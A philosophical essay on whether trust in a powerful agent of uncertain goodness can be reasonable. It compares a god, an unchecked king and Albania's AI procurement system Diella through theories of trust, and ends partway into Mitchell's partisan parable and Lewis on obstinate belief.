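# Whether one can reasonably trust a powerful agent whose goodness is uncertain

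## What the question asks

People sometimes have to decide whether to trust an agent that could do them great good or great harm, that they cannot easily check or resist, and that may or may not be good. Theologians have discussed this problem in relation to God, political writers in relation to rulers, and more recently it has come up in relation to artificial intelligence. The question is whether such trust can be reasonable, and what, if anything, would have to be true of the agent or the world to make it so.

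The first case is a woman who has prayed all her life to a god she believes is almighty. Her child dies of an illness that such a god could have cured. She can think of no reason for the god to allow this and has no way to find out whether there was one. She has to decide whether she still trusts the god.

A farmer lives under a king whom no court can try. The king has ruled mildly for ten years and now, with an enemy on the border, he wants the right to levy troops and taxes without asking anyone. He may well use that power mildly too, but if he does not, the farmer will have no way to take it back.

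The third case is real. On 18 September 2025 the Albanian parliament ratified a government that included Diella, an AI system that began as a chatbot on a state website, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. It was assigned to take part in public procurement. According to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, the government never named a person as legally responsible for the system's decisions. A year later, prosecutors were investigating an alleged tender-rigging scheme in the state agency that built and runs Diella, though nothing so far indicates that anyone used the system itself for this. It was still unclear what part, if any, Diella played in tenders. When Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new model of procurement, he announced a second system called Gjoni. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes his promise that anyone with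 concerns will be able to check the process by hand. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the same presentation, he adds that humans will still make the decisions. Albanians have therefore had to trust an AI system with rather less than Diella's ministerial title suggests. If a government asked the public to trust such a system with more, the public's position would begin to resemble the farmer's.

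### Reliance, trust and assurance

To rely on something happening, a person only has to plan around the supposition that it will, in a formulation by the philosopher Richard Holton that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. A person can rely on a chair or the weather this way, even with doubts. Trust involves more than reliance. If a shelf gives way and a vase breaks, the owner may be disappointed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by the shelf. She could rightly feel betrayed by a friend who promised to look after the vase and then sold it. Most philosophers therefore treat trust as reliance on someone who has discretion in the matter, together with a further attitude that makes betrayal possible. They disagree about what that attitude is, but the best-known candidate is an expectation of goodwill.

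Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, held that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", and she counted firms and government bodies as agents. It is debatable whether a system like Diella is enough of an agent to be trusted. A company bidding for an Albanian contract may only rely on the software, and trust or not trust the officials who run it.

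The discretion matters as much as the attitude. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A trusts B to drive the car straight home but then secretly follows B the whole way, and so no longer seems to be trusting B. A parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance has not stopped trusting in the same way, plausibly because the insurance reduces the parent's loss but leaves the teenager as free as before. Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, lists force, deceit and manipulation among the ways of making people reliable without trust. These methods tend to take a lot of effort, because somebody has to do the watching and the threatening. They also tend to be fragile, because a person who complies out of fear has no reason to continue once the threat is gone.

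Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994), in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, use "assurance" for the belief that another party's incentives will lead it to cooperate, whatever its character. Trust, for them, is a bias towards thinking well of a partner about whom one has incomplete information. Philosophers mean something richer by trust, since this definition does not explain betrayal, but the contrast with assurance holds on either meaning. They surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents. The Americans expressed more trust in other people in general, and the Japanese considered it more useful to deal with others through personal relations. These survey answers do not show how people behaved, but they fit the idea that a society can have a great deal of secure cooperation and only modest trust.

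Reiersen (2017), in *Trust as a Booster*, concludes that cooperation inside a closed business network needs no trust. The members deal with each other repeatedly, know one another's records, and can punish a cheat, so honesty is in their interest. Trust becomes important with strangers, when no prospect of future reward or punishment keeps them honest. A powerful agent is like such a stranger, only more so. If nobody can punish it, the people who depend on it lack a major source of assurance and must either trust it or do without confidence.

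### What one trusts, and with what justification

You might trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. This is three-place trust, which relates a truster, a trusted person and a task. In two-place trust, one person trusts another with no particular task or outcome in mind. Most philosophers take the three-place kind to be basic. Katherine Hawley, for instance, defines two-place trust as reliance on someone to fulfil whatever commitments she may have. Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without thinking of any task. Simpson also holds that the two kinds are distinct, partly on the ground that two-place trust invites trust in return. If I trust you to change my tyre, the fitting response is to change it, and it would be odd for you to trust me to change yours. If I simply trust you, the fitting response is to trust me. This argument looks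 sound for friends, but it is less clear that a subject who trusts a king hopes for the king's trust in return.

Trusting a powerful agent with one task (three-place trust) carries much of the risk of trusting it in general (two-place trust). Someone who trusts a neighbour with the plants risks the plants and perhaps the door key. But even if the farmer resolves to trust the king only with the defence of the border, he cannot limit the risk to that task, because the king can turn the same army on him.

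"Reasonable" also needs a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it is rational for the truster, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted person is in fact trustworthy. Trust can be one without the other. An investor who checks the accounts and references but is still ruined by a skilled fraud had justified trust that was not well-grounded. Someone who hands his savings to an honest broker without checking anything about him has well-grounded trust that is not justified. The question about powerful agents concerns justified trust, so whether the king turns tyrant or stays mild does not settle whether the farmer was reasonable to support him.

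Not trusting someone is different from distrusting them, and most of us do neither towards most strangers. Distrust is also more than a decision not to rely on someone. If I don't count on a colleague because she is very busy, she won't mind, but she would probably be hurt to learn that I suspected her of something. So the farmer who opposes the new powers need not be accusing the king of anything. But Simpson gives an example in which withholding trust does seem to be a slight. If I ask you the way to the station, thank you, and immediately ask the person next to you the same question, I have slighted you, even if I merely withheld trust. Perhaps withholding trust slights someone only if they could fairly have expected to be trusted. It is hard to see how anyone, even a king, could fairly expect people to trust him with powers they can never take back.

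### What makes an agent powerful

In this report, an agent is powerful if those who depend on it cannot fully monitor, punish or escape it, and if some of its errors are irreversible. These conditions come in degrees. The god in the first case meets them completely. The king meets most of them, although subjects have sometimes emigrated or deposed their rulers. Diella hardly meets them as long as officials make the decisions and outsiders can audit those decisions, but the lack of a legally responsible person already limits punishment.

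An experiment helps to show what people lose when the agent they trust is powerful. *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship* (Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2005) defines an act of trust as voluntarily exposing oneself to more good and more harm from what another person does. It measures trust by how much "fate control" a person hands over, meaning how far her outcome depends on the other's conduct. Subjects played repeated rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In one version, a player won 10 points when both cooperated and lost 30 when she cooperated and the other cheated. Before the second round she could raise these stakes to 11 and 33 or lower them to 9 and 27, and she had similar choices in later rounds. A cautious player could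 therefore cooperate while little was at stake and trust more as her partner proved reliable. Cooperation was very high across six studies of this design, reaching about 95 per cent in some.

The farmer cannot adjust his reliance in this way. He was born under the king, who had fate control over him before he could consent to it, and the new powers come all at once or not at all. Much of his reliance is forced, and he can decide only his attitude and a few acts of support or resistance. People who must rely on someone they distrust usually try to keep him at a safe distance, but this may be impossible with a powerful agent.

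### Four doubts about goodness

Someone who calls an agent's goodness uncertain may doubt its competence, its concern for others, its values, or whether it would stay good without checks on its power. A king could fall short in any of these ways. He may love his people but be a hopeless general. He may be an excellent general who does not care what happens to his people. He may be both able and devoted but sincerely believe that burning heretics is good for the heretics. Or he may be able, devoted and decent only as long as a parliament can refuse him money.

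The first two doubts correspond to conditions in nearly every account of trust, that the trusted person be competent and willing to do what one relies on him to do. (Accounts differ on whether the willingness must come from caring about the truster.) The doubt about values is familiar too. Jones pointed out that we can expect people to be reliably benevolent towards us and still not trust them, because the values that shape their benevolence are not the ones we need. It is harder to judge in advance how more power would affect an agent's values, and the contrast between trust and assurance explains why. While the parliament controls the king's money, a good king and a merely prudent one may behave alike, so the farmer cannot tell from ten years of mild rule alone whether the mildness comes from good character or good incentives.

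The four doubts also apply differently to the three agents. An all-knowing and almighty god cannot be incompetent and has no more power to gain, so the bereaved woman can doubt only whether the god cares about her and whether its values are right. With a king or an AI system, all four doubts apply, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others. A procurement system that catches every arithmetical error in a bid has shown that it is competent, but not what it would do with a minister's authority.

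### A guarantee, or a moral order

Trust in such an agent might require a guarantee, meaning a reason that rules out the bad outcome, either by proof that the agent is good or by constraints that leave it unable to do the harm. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if we had a guarantee that people would pull through for us, we would have no need to trust them. This is clearest for constraints, which make trust unnecessary by providing assurance. A proof of goodness would leave the agent free to do harm while showing that it will not, so one might still call the resulting attitude trust, though it would involve no risk.

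The other candidate is a moral order, meaning some feature of reality, such as a just God or a law of history, that makes good ends prevail or makes pursuing them worthwhile. A moral order need not imply anything about the agent in question. The farmer might think the king could well be wicked and support him anyway, believing that injustice never lasts. The woman cannot reason this way so easily, because the moral order would have to come from the same being whose goodness she doubts, so she cannot use it to settle that doubt.

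Both requirements are ambiguous between a claim about the truster's mind and a claim about the world. "One must believe that there is a moral order" differs from "there must be a moral order", since someone may believe in a moral order that does not exist, and an atheist may live in a universe governed by a just God. If trust requires belief, then one person who rejects the moral order and yet reasonably trusts a powerful agent would refute the requirement. If trust requires only that the order exist, her case does not refute it, since the order might exist without her knowing. But then a defender of the requirement has to explain how a fact she is unaware of could affect whether she is reasonable, given that justified trust depends on what the truster has to go on. Requiring belief also needs an argument. If Holton is right that relying on something requires only planning around a supposition,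 it is not obvious why trust should require a conviction about the universe.

Analysis of the concept of trust and arguments about God or a moral order can show what trust requires and whether those requirements are coherent, but not that a given king or machine meets them. Formal models show what follows from assumed odds and stakes. Experiments show how people trust and how they treat those who trust them, mostly with small sums at risk. The history of rulers shows what human beings have done with unchecked power, and observation of AI systems shows how they behave under the conditions observed. Simpson separates normative enquiry, which could justify trust, from descriptive enquiry, which explains what causes it. He adds that each should inform the other, because reasons that would justify trust must be ones that actual people could have. How much the facts about odds can settle depends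 on what trust is. *Risk and Trust* (2012), a handbook chapter, describes one tradition, following Hobbes, in which trust is a kind of risk assessment, and another in which trusting someone means relying on them willingly for habitual, social or moral reasons, without calculating the risk. On the Hobbesian view, a good enough estimate of the odds and stakes would nearly answer the farmer's question, while on the other view he could have that estimate and still not know whether to trust his king.

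## What trust requires of the one who is trusted

The farmer's king is a useful test case for theories of trust because he is powerful, has so far been helpful, and has unknown motives. Suppose he is at least a competent ruler. If the farmer trusts the king, he relies on him to be willing to rule well, and the theories differ over what more the farmer must expect. Theories that treat trust as a kind of risk assessment require nothing more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual complaint that these theories leave no difference between trusting someone and merely relying on him. The other theories are attempts to explain that difference.

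### Interest and goodwill

Russell Hardin explained trustworthiness by self-interest. On his "encapsulated interests" account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a trustworthy person wants to keep up her relationship with the truster, so she makes the truster's interests part of her own. Trust is appropriate when the truster can reasonably expect this of her. So as long as a king needs taxes and recruits from people who could refuse to provide them, a farmer can trust him without knowing whether he is kind. This is an attraction of the theory, because a ruler's needs are often easier to see than his feelings.

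Once a king can collect taxes without asking, he has no material reason to keep on good terms with taxpayers, and so no material reason to count their interests among his own. Shemmer (2025), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, reads Hardin as requiring only "some desire or other" to maintain the relationship, so an all-powerful king might still qualify if he enjoyed being loved. But then taxpayers would have to know what the king enjoys, and Hardin's theory would lose its appeal.

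A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a problem for Hardin's account even when the trusted person still needs the people who trust him. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. He serves enough of their interests to preserve the relationship but ignores their interest in not being objectified, which doesn't threaten the relationship as long as they don't know. He seems to be trustworthy on Hardin's account, but the women would surely disagree if they knew. A defender could reply that trust is three-place (one person trusts another to do something), so the women can trust him over pay and hours if not over his attitude to them. This is right, but it doesn't explain why they would feel betrayed on learning why he had paid them properly.

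Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill, and not only on their habits, as Kant's neighbours did when they set their clocks by his. Her first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill. She points out that the discretion we give people when we trust them lets them disguise ill will. A plumber or a surgeon who harms us on purpose can pass it off as an honest mistake, keep our trust, and harm us again.

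Baier offers two standards for reasonable trust, and the king meets only the lower one. The higher standard is having good grounds for confidence in the other's goodwill. Ten years of mild rule are weak grounds, since prudence alone could explain them. The lower standard is having no good grounds to expect ill will or indifference, and the farmer has none. That seems enough for the strangers we pass in a library, one of Baier's examples, since few of them are dangerous and we could call for help. It is much less convincing for someone who could do enormous harm and hide it.

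Power does not destroy goodwill in the way that it can destroy a need, but it may leave goodwill as the only motive for keeping trust. Shemmer reads Baier as requiring no particular motive, provided that the motives for keeping trust outweigh the motives for breaking it. Baier's text supports this only in part. She imagines a husband who can sensibly go on trusting a wife with mixed motives while he is confident that the loyal ones will outweigh the others. If he decides that only fear keeps her to her duties, his trust has turned into reliance on a threat. The king's motives may be mixed in the same way, and the new powers would remove any fear of parliament that has helped keep him loyal.

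An agent with goodwill must also keep to what it was trusted to do. In Baier's view, a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple to improve it has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well. A king who borrows the border levies to help the farmer by draining his marsh might be making the same mistake.

Critics have asked whether trust needs goodwill at all. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism alone, an example that C. Thi Nguyen repeats in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. Others have argued that relying on goodwill is not enough for trust. In Holton's example, a confidence trickster relies on his victim's kindness but does not trust him. Zac Cogley replied to Holton that trust includes a belief that the other person owes us goodwill, and the trickster does not believe his victim owes him any. Cogley's account seems to fit rulers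 well, since many subjects think their king owes them goodwill, and if he had none, they would call him a traitor to them, not just a disappointment.

### Being counted on

In her early work, Jones tried to repair Baier's view. She widened goodwill to include conscientiousness, so that the account covers O'Neill's doctor. She also noticed that people sometimes find trust unwelcome, and that they object to our counting on them rather than to our good opinion of their goodwill. So she added a second expectation, that the other person will be "favorably moved by the thought" that we are counting on her. Trust on this view is a kind of optimism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as a feeling that need not include a belief that the person will do what we trust her to do. The farmer could therefore trust the king without a settled opinion about how he will rule. Whether the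 farmer's optimism would be reasonable is a separate question, and an unexplained record of mildness supports it only a little.

Jones later gave this view up. We often trust people without expecting friendly feeling from them, and if goodwill is widened to cover every decent motive, she wrote, it becomes "a meaningless catchall", including motives that may not be directed at the truster at all. She kept the second expectation and made it central. In her later view, a trustworthy person is competent and treats someone's counting on her to do something as a reason to do it. Such a person might act from love or duty, but not from indifference or ill will, because an indifferent or hateful person is unlikely to see another's reliance as a reason for anything.

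Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit hold a similar theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think the truster makes his reliance clear and expects this "manifest fact" to influence the other person when she freely decides what to do. Parents hope for this sort of response when they lend a teenager the car to try to make him more responsible.

On both theories, the farmer needs to know only whether his dependence matters to the king. But he can't learn this from the king's record while parliament has power over the king. If the king had the new powers and could ignore the farmer without consequences, but still treated the farmer's reliance as a reason to act, he would clearly be trustworthy. However, the farmer would find this out only after granting the powers.

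Another difficulty is the number of people who rely on a powerful agent. A neighbour who agrees to water the plants knows who is counting on her and for what. A king knows that a great many people depend on him, and some of them want opposite things. Jones pointed out that two people may count on someone to do incompatible things, so that being trustworthy to one means being untrustworthy to the other. If the miller is counting on the king to dam the river and the farmer is counting on him to leave it alone, their reliance alone does not determine what a trustworthy king would do.

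The main objection to theories of this kind is that people often trust someone who doesn't know it. Baier says that we fall asleep on trains, trusting the strangers beside us not to take advantage. If she is right to call this trust, the theories are incomplete. McGeer and Pettit could answer that they are describing one important kind of trust, not every kind. The objection also has less force for rulers, because a king who asks a country for emergency powers knows he is asking it to count on him.

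### Holding someone to account

Holton argued that trust depends on the truster's attitude. To trust someone, on his theory, is to rely on her while taking the "participant stance" towards her, which means treating her as a person responsible for her actions and being ready to feel betrayed if she fails. The farmer therefore trusts the king if he relies on him in this way, whatever the king's motives. The king's power makes no difference either, since people can resent a tyrant they cannot punish.

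This makes trust very easy to have, and critics have said that it doesn't explain when feeling betrayed is justified. A person may fail us by accident. Katherine Hawley imagined a partner who comes to rely on her to make dinner every night. He treats her as a responsible person, but he knows she would hate to make dinner a matter of trust. If she stops cooking, she has not betrayed him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Urban Walker answers that trusters expect others to act as they should, and not just as they probably will. Walker allows the trusted person almost any motive, including pride in her role and fear of penalties. Once the king has his powers, he will have no penalties to fear, though he may still have pride. But on Walker's account, the farmer needs some basis for saying what the king should do for him.

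For Hawley, trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. If I get used to eating his leftovers, I am relying on him, but I can't complain if he eats it all himself one day. If we have been planning our lunches together and I have told him how much I look forward to them, he may owe me an apology. Hawley counts people as trustworthy if they act in accordance with their commitments, whatever their motives.

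A farmer can trust a king whose motives are unknown, provided that the king has committed himself. If the king swore at his coronation to protect his subjects' property, the farmer can trust him to do so, even if he acts out of vanity. But if a king who has promised nothing stops being kind after ten years, the farmer will be worse off without having been betrayed. An agent powerful enough to refuse all commitments can therefore avoid betraying anyone in this sense, but then no one can trust it either.

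Hawley allows that a role can confer a commitment, even an unwelcome one, so the king may have commitments that he never chose, and people will argue about what they are. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) compares moral, responsiveness-based and commitment-based conceptions of trust for political purposes, and prefers the last. It concludes that political trust, so conceived, depends on a "contestable public normative space", which presumably means that citizens must be able to dispute in public what their rulers have undertaken to do. A king who controls the courts and the printing presses can make his commitments mean very little without openly breaking one. Hawley also doubted that a state or a company can be a party to this kind of relationship, because she thought that the distinction between trust and reliance did not carry over to groups. *Trusting groups* (Bennett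 2023) concedes that her arguments put the burden of proof on those who believe in group trust, but still defends the idea.

Andrew Kirton's counterexample to Hawley, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The officers were fairly safe on lifeboats, while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers were committed to saving officers first, but the sailor trusted them to ignore that commitment. They saved the officers first, he nearly drowned, and he felt betrayed. Hawley understands commitments broadly enough that she might have answered that the rescuers also had an implicit commitment to save whoever was in most danger. But the more commitments a theory attributes to people who never made or wanted them, the less those commitments help anyone predict what those people will do.

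Shemmer finds that almost all these theories leave unclear what a trusted person should do when something unforeseen happens. Suppose Limor asks Deedee to deliver a package to the Clarkes, but the Clarkes have moved to Dubai, or a frightened child opens the door and says that her parents never came home. Limor cannot list every such possibility in advance, and a general rule such as "if in doubt, bring it back" would go badly wrong if someone had attached a time bomb to the package. Deedee could have goodwill and be committed to delivering the package and still not know what to do. Shemmer proposes, roughly, that she should act as Limor would have wanted, given Limor's aim, if Limor had foreseen the situation. It is fairly clear what this requires when one person sends one package, but not when a king commands an army on behalf of a whole population. Suppose he raises troops against an invader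 who then goes home, and plague breaks out the same month. His oath to defend the realm doesn't settle whether he should use the troops to close the roads, and his subjects would have wanted different things.

### Trust without questions

All of these philosophers assume that trust is an attitude towards an agent. Nguyen describes another form of trust, which he calls the unquestioning attitude. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it while generally disposed not to question whether it will do its job. A climber can trust a rope this way, and a walker can trust the ground. Someone who tests each step while crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but, Nguyen says, does not yet trust it.

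By this definition, a farmer who has stopped wondering about the king trusts him, whatever the farmer believes about the king's character. If he supports the king but inspects every new levy for signs of abuse, he is relying on the king without trusting him. Trust comes in degrees and allows for occasional doubt. The trusted thing need not be an agent, so an Albanian official who accepted a procurement system's results without questioning them would be trusting the software.

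Nguyen answers the objection that a rope can't betray anyone by noting that people speak of being betrayed by their own shaking hands or failing memory, though he does not mean that the hands deserve blame. He argues that when we stop questioning a thing, we make it part of our own functioning, so its failure shocks us as the failure of a part of ourselves would. Sanford Goldberg instead explains anger at a broken phone as anger at the manufacturer. But a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope needs to know what has happened to it since it left the factory, and the makers of some machine-learning systems don't understand how their own products work.

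Nguyen presents unquestioning trust as one form of trust among others, and he thinks that limited beings often need it, since nobody can question everything. An agent's power makes this kind of trust more tempting, because it is tiring to keep questioning something that one can neither avoid nor change. Power also makes it more dangerous, because if the agent turns bad, the people who have stopped questioning it will probably be the last to notice.

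### Whether a guarantee leaves anything to trust

The argument that a guarantee would make trust unnecessary has two premises: to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to her, and a guarantee removes that vulnerability. The conclusion is that a person who has a guarantee does not trust.

Whether this works depends on what "vulnerable" means. If it means that the other person could do the harm if she chose, then making her unable to do it removes the vulnerability, but knowing that she is good does not. If it means that, for all the truster knows, the other person may do the harm, then either removes it. Baier seems closer to the first meaning when she describes a truster as confident that the other will not harm her, although he could. Ordinary cases favour it too. A woman married for forty years may be quite certain that her husband won't poison her soup. It would be strange to conclude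 that she doesn't trust him, and if he did poison it, he would have betrayed her.

Most of the other theories also allow for certainty. In Holton's theory, the wife can be ready to feel betrayed by something she is sure will never happen. In Hawley's, she can be sure her husband will keep his commitments. In Nguyen's, people who trust stop asking questions, and they may stop because they are certain.

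Paul Faulkner finds a tension between acting on trust and acting on evidence, because we don't seem to trust a person if we need evidence before we believe that she will do something. If the farmer supported the king only because an infallible oracle told him that the king was good, he would have what Faulkner calls predictive trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this as reliance together with a belief that the other person will take care of things. Someone can disappoint predictive trust but not betray it. Faulkner's affective trust adds the expectation that the other person ought to prove dependable, and will do so for that reason. After hearing the oracle, the farmer wouldn't need affective trust to make his decision, but he could have it as well, since he could still think that the king owed him decent treatment.

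The argument therefore works against demanding constraint, but not against demanding certainty about character. Someone who refuses to trust the king until the king is unable to do harm is asking for assurance rather than trust. Proof that the king is good would be compatible with trust, but trust does not require it on any of these theories.

Constraints rarely cover everything, though. Baier calls trust in a contract a limiting case, in which people take fewer risks for the sake of lesser goods. She points out that she could not list every method her plumber may use to clear the drains unless she were a plumber herself, and that it would not occur to her to make him promise not to plant explosives. Parliament's control of the king's money gives the farmer assurance about taxes, but he still has to decide whether to trust the king with command of the army.

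### Trust between unequals

Baier complained that moral philosophers had modelled trust on agreements between adults of roughly equal power, who can punish each other for a breach. Infants make no contracts with their parents, but they depend on them for everything and usually trust them without being won over first, until something destroys the trust. Trust in God is similar, since nothing a believer cares about will thrive if God wills otherwise. But parents are also vulnerable to their children, whose power grows every year, while God is vulnerable to no one, so Baier thinks we can learn little about trust between people from what theologians have written about trust in God. The king's new powers would make him less like a parent and more like a god.

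According to *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, a person who depends on someone only because he has no choice relies on him but does not trust him. So a farmer who would leave the country if the border were open does not trust the king, but one who would stay anyway may trust him, even though he can't leave. For Baier, the best reason for confidence in a stronger party is that the two share a good, as when harm to a child also harms a loving parent. Weaker motives, such as a parent's wish to continue the family name, can also be reasons for confidence. A king who wants to leave his heirs a prosperous country has a motive of this kind, whether or not he needs the farmer's consent.

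Trust between unequals can be sensible but morally bad. Under Baier's test, a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about the reliance. In her main example, a husband leaves the care of his children to his wife and relies on her fear of poverty to keep her loyal. If the wife realised this, she would start looking for ways to become less vulnerable to him. Love and professional pride usually survive the discovery that someone relies on them, and may grow stronger.

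Suppose a king got his powers because of an enemy on the border. The enemy has since gone home, and the king keeps the levies because his subjects don't know. This relationship fails the test, because if his subjects learned that he was relying on their ignorance, they would ask what was happening at the border and soon find out. It would be different if he kept only the positions of his troops secret. His subjects could know that he was relying on their ignorance, and why, and still be content not to know. Baier makes a similar exception for intelligence officers.

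The test applies to the farmer as well. Suppose he trusts the king only because the king wrongly believes that he still needs parliament. If the king learned that the farmer was relying on this mistake, he would correct it, so the trust is corrupt on the farmer's side too, although it is hard to blame the farmer much.

Fear is a harder case than ignorance because the test assumes that people who learn that someone is relying on their fear will try to escape it. Baier admits that if people normally lacked this much spirit, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust" might pass. Great power could let such forms pass even when people have plenty of spirit. Subjects who cannot resist the king may just become more frightened when they learn that he relies on their terror. The relationship would then pass because of the king's strength, which cannot be right. Baier did not claim that hers was the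 only test, and it seems to need another condition, perhaps that the weaker party must be able to act on what he learns.

She also worried that the test looks at two people at a time and ignores the network of relationships around them, that it barely applies to brief encounters, and that checking may damage healthy trust. This last worry counts for less when the other party is a king, since an unnecessary inquiry is likely to do less harm than an unnoticed tyrant.

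### What the analysis can settle

Some philosophers have concluded from the number of competing theories that there are several forms of trust. If they are right, the farmer may trust the king in Holton's sense but not in Hawley's, and there need be no further fact about whether he really trusts him. The farmer can still use the analysis to work out that relying on a completely constrained king is not trust, and whether he could complain of betrayal if things went wrong. He can also use it to decide what to ask about the king. If he accepts Hardin's theory, he should ask what the king will need from him next year, and if he accepts Hawley's, he should ask what the king has promised and whether the king has kept his word before.

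But two farmers could agree on every definition and still disagree about whether this king will keep his oath. The definitions also don't require either of them to decide now. In *Trust and Distrust*, D'Cruz describes an agnostic "wait and see" attitude, free of the fear and contempt that usually come with distrust. This may seem the natural attitude toward an agent whose motives are unknown. Whether a farmer can safely wait depends on how close the enemy is and whether the king will still let him refuse next year.

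## How much contrary evidence trust can survive

The farmer has not yet decided whether to trust the king. Someone who already trusts an agent faces a different problem when that agent begins to do things that look bad. In the best-known story about this problem, a partisan in the resistance of an occupied country meets a stranger, and they spend the night talking. The stranger says that he is on the side of the resistance, that he is in fact its commander, and that the partisan must have faith in him whatever happens. The partisan is deeply impressed and promises to trust him.

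The partisan and the Stranger never talk privately again. People sometimes see the Stranger helping members of the resistance, and sometimes see him in police uniform, handing patriots over to the occupiers. Either way, the partisan tells his friends, "He is on our side." When he asks the Stranger for help, he is thankful if he gets it and says that the Stranger knows best if he doesn't. His friends ask what the Stranger would have to do to change his mind, and he refuses to answer. They complain that if this is what being on their side means, the sooner the Stranger goes over to the other side the better.

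The philosopher Basil Mitchell told this story in a symposium on religious belief, Flew, Hare and Mitchell's *Theology & Falsification* (1971). The partisan stands for a believer and the Stranger for God. Brown writes in the memoir *Basil Mitchell* that the story became a common example of how philosophers had oversimplified the contrast between confirming and refuting God's existence.

### The exchange with Flew and Hare

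Mitchell was answering Antony Flew, who had begun the symposium with a story of his own. Two explorers find a clearing in the jungle where flowers grow among weeds. One says a gardener must look after it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but no gardener appears. The believer says the gardener must be invisible, then that he must also be intangible and have no scent. Eventually the sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener.

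Flew argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so someone who would let nothing count against his claim is not really claiming anything. His main example was a child dying of throat cancer. People say that God loves us as a father loves his children, but the child's human father is frantic to help, while God shows no obvious concern. Believers may reply that God's love is not merely human, but Flew then asked, "what is this apparent guarantee really a guarantee against?"

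R. M. Hare conceded Flew's argument and took a different approach. He imagined a lunatic who is convinced that all Oxford dons want to murder him. His friends introduce him to one kindly don after another, but he attributes the kindness to cunning. The lunatic asserts nothing by Flew's test, yet he plainly differs from the rest of us in a way that matters. Hare called such an outlook a "blik" and thought that everyone has bliks. In his view, sane people have one about dons, and he had one about the steel in his car's steering, which he trusted without knowing it would hold.

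Most drivers have never tested the steel in their cars, as Hare says, but a driver who read that the manufacturer had recalled his model would stop driving it, and we would think him foolish if he didn't. Hare also insists that having the right blik matters, but he gives no way to find out which one is right. On his account, a courtier who trusts the king whatever he does and a rebel who suspects him whatever he does would just have different bliks, and the farmer could learn nothing from either.

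Mitchell took a position between the other two. Unlike the lunatic, the partisan admits that the arrests count against his belief, and he has a reason for holding it, which is the character of the Stranger he met. But he will not let the arrests count decisively, because he has committed himself. Mitchell said that nobody can say in advance how long the partisan could go on like this before it became silly. It depends on the impression the Stranger made at the start and on how the partisan takes the later events. He is reasonable only if he feels the full force of the conflict, and he is thoughtless or insane if he blandly dismisses those events.

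This seems a good answer to Flew's point about meaning. Few wives could say what would convince them that their husbands were murderers, but they still mean something when they say that their husbands are not. The answer helps the partisan less. He could lie awake over every arrest and never change his mind, so his suffering does not show that he is weighing the evidence properly.

### The weight of one night

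The partisan trusts the Stranger because of the night they spent talking, which left him certain that the man was sincere and constant. But a police agent sent to infiltrate the resistance would also have tried to seem sincere, and the police would presumably have picked someone good at it. The partisan's impression is strong evidence only if an impostor would probably have failed to create it. That might be so if the partisan were an unusually good judge of people, or if the Stranger had told him things only the commander could know, but Mitchell mentions nothing like that.

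The Stranger's later conduct does not obviously help either. A resistance leader working under cover in the police would have to arrest some patriots, and a police agent working under cover in the resistance would have to rescue some. The mixture of rescues and arrests may therefore leave the partisan about as confident in the Stranger as he was after the first night. Formal models of updating on good behaviour express this point numerically.

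The partisan could learn more from the details. The Stranger is probably working for the occupiers if he rescues couriers and arrests the ablest commanders, but probably not if the people he arrests tend to escape a week later. The partisan can consider whom the Stranger arrested and whom he rescued without testing him or breaking any promise. We could reasonably say that the partisan's trust has become a refusal to look if he will not consider facts that he already has, or could easily get, and that would help distinguish a friend from an enemy. It is unclear from Mitchell's account whether he has reached that point. He feels the arrests as a trial of his faith, but his only reported comment on them is that the Stranger is on his side.

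The partisan is also risking other people's lives. The patriots in the police van never met the Stranger and never promised him anything. A man may stake his own savings on a friend's honesty, but staking his neighbours' savings is harder to justify. The same problem arises in trusting a powerful agent, because its actions nearly always affect other people.

The usual objection to applying the story to God is that the Stranger has an excuse God lacks. The Stranger has to deceive the occupiers because they are stronger than he is. An almighty god has nobody to fear, and could rescue every patriot without giving himself away. A believer can still say that God has reasons we can't see, and skeptical theists hold that we should not expect to see them. But those reasons can't be the same as the Stranger's. A king falls between the two. He can say that he had to billet troops on the farm because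 the enemy was near, and sometimes this will be true, but the more power he has, the less often it will be.

### Lewis on obstinacy

The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis defended an attitude much like the partisan's in his essay "On Obstinacy in Belief" (in a collection published online by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015). He did not expect anyone to become a Christian without evidence. But he thought that Christians who already believe are right to discount some of the apparent evidence against their belief, and he argued that this follows from what they believe.

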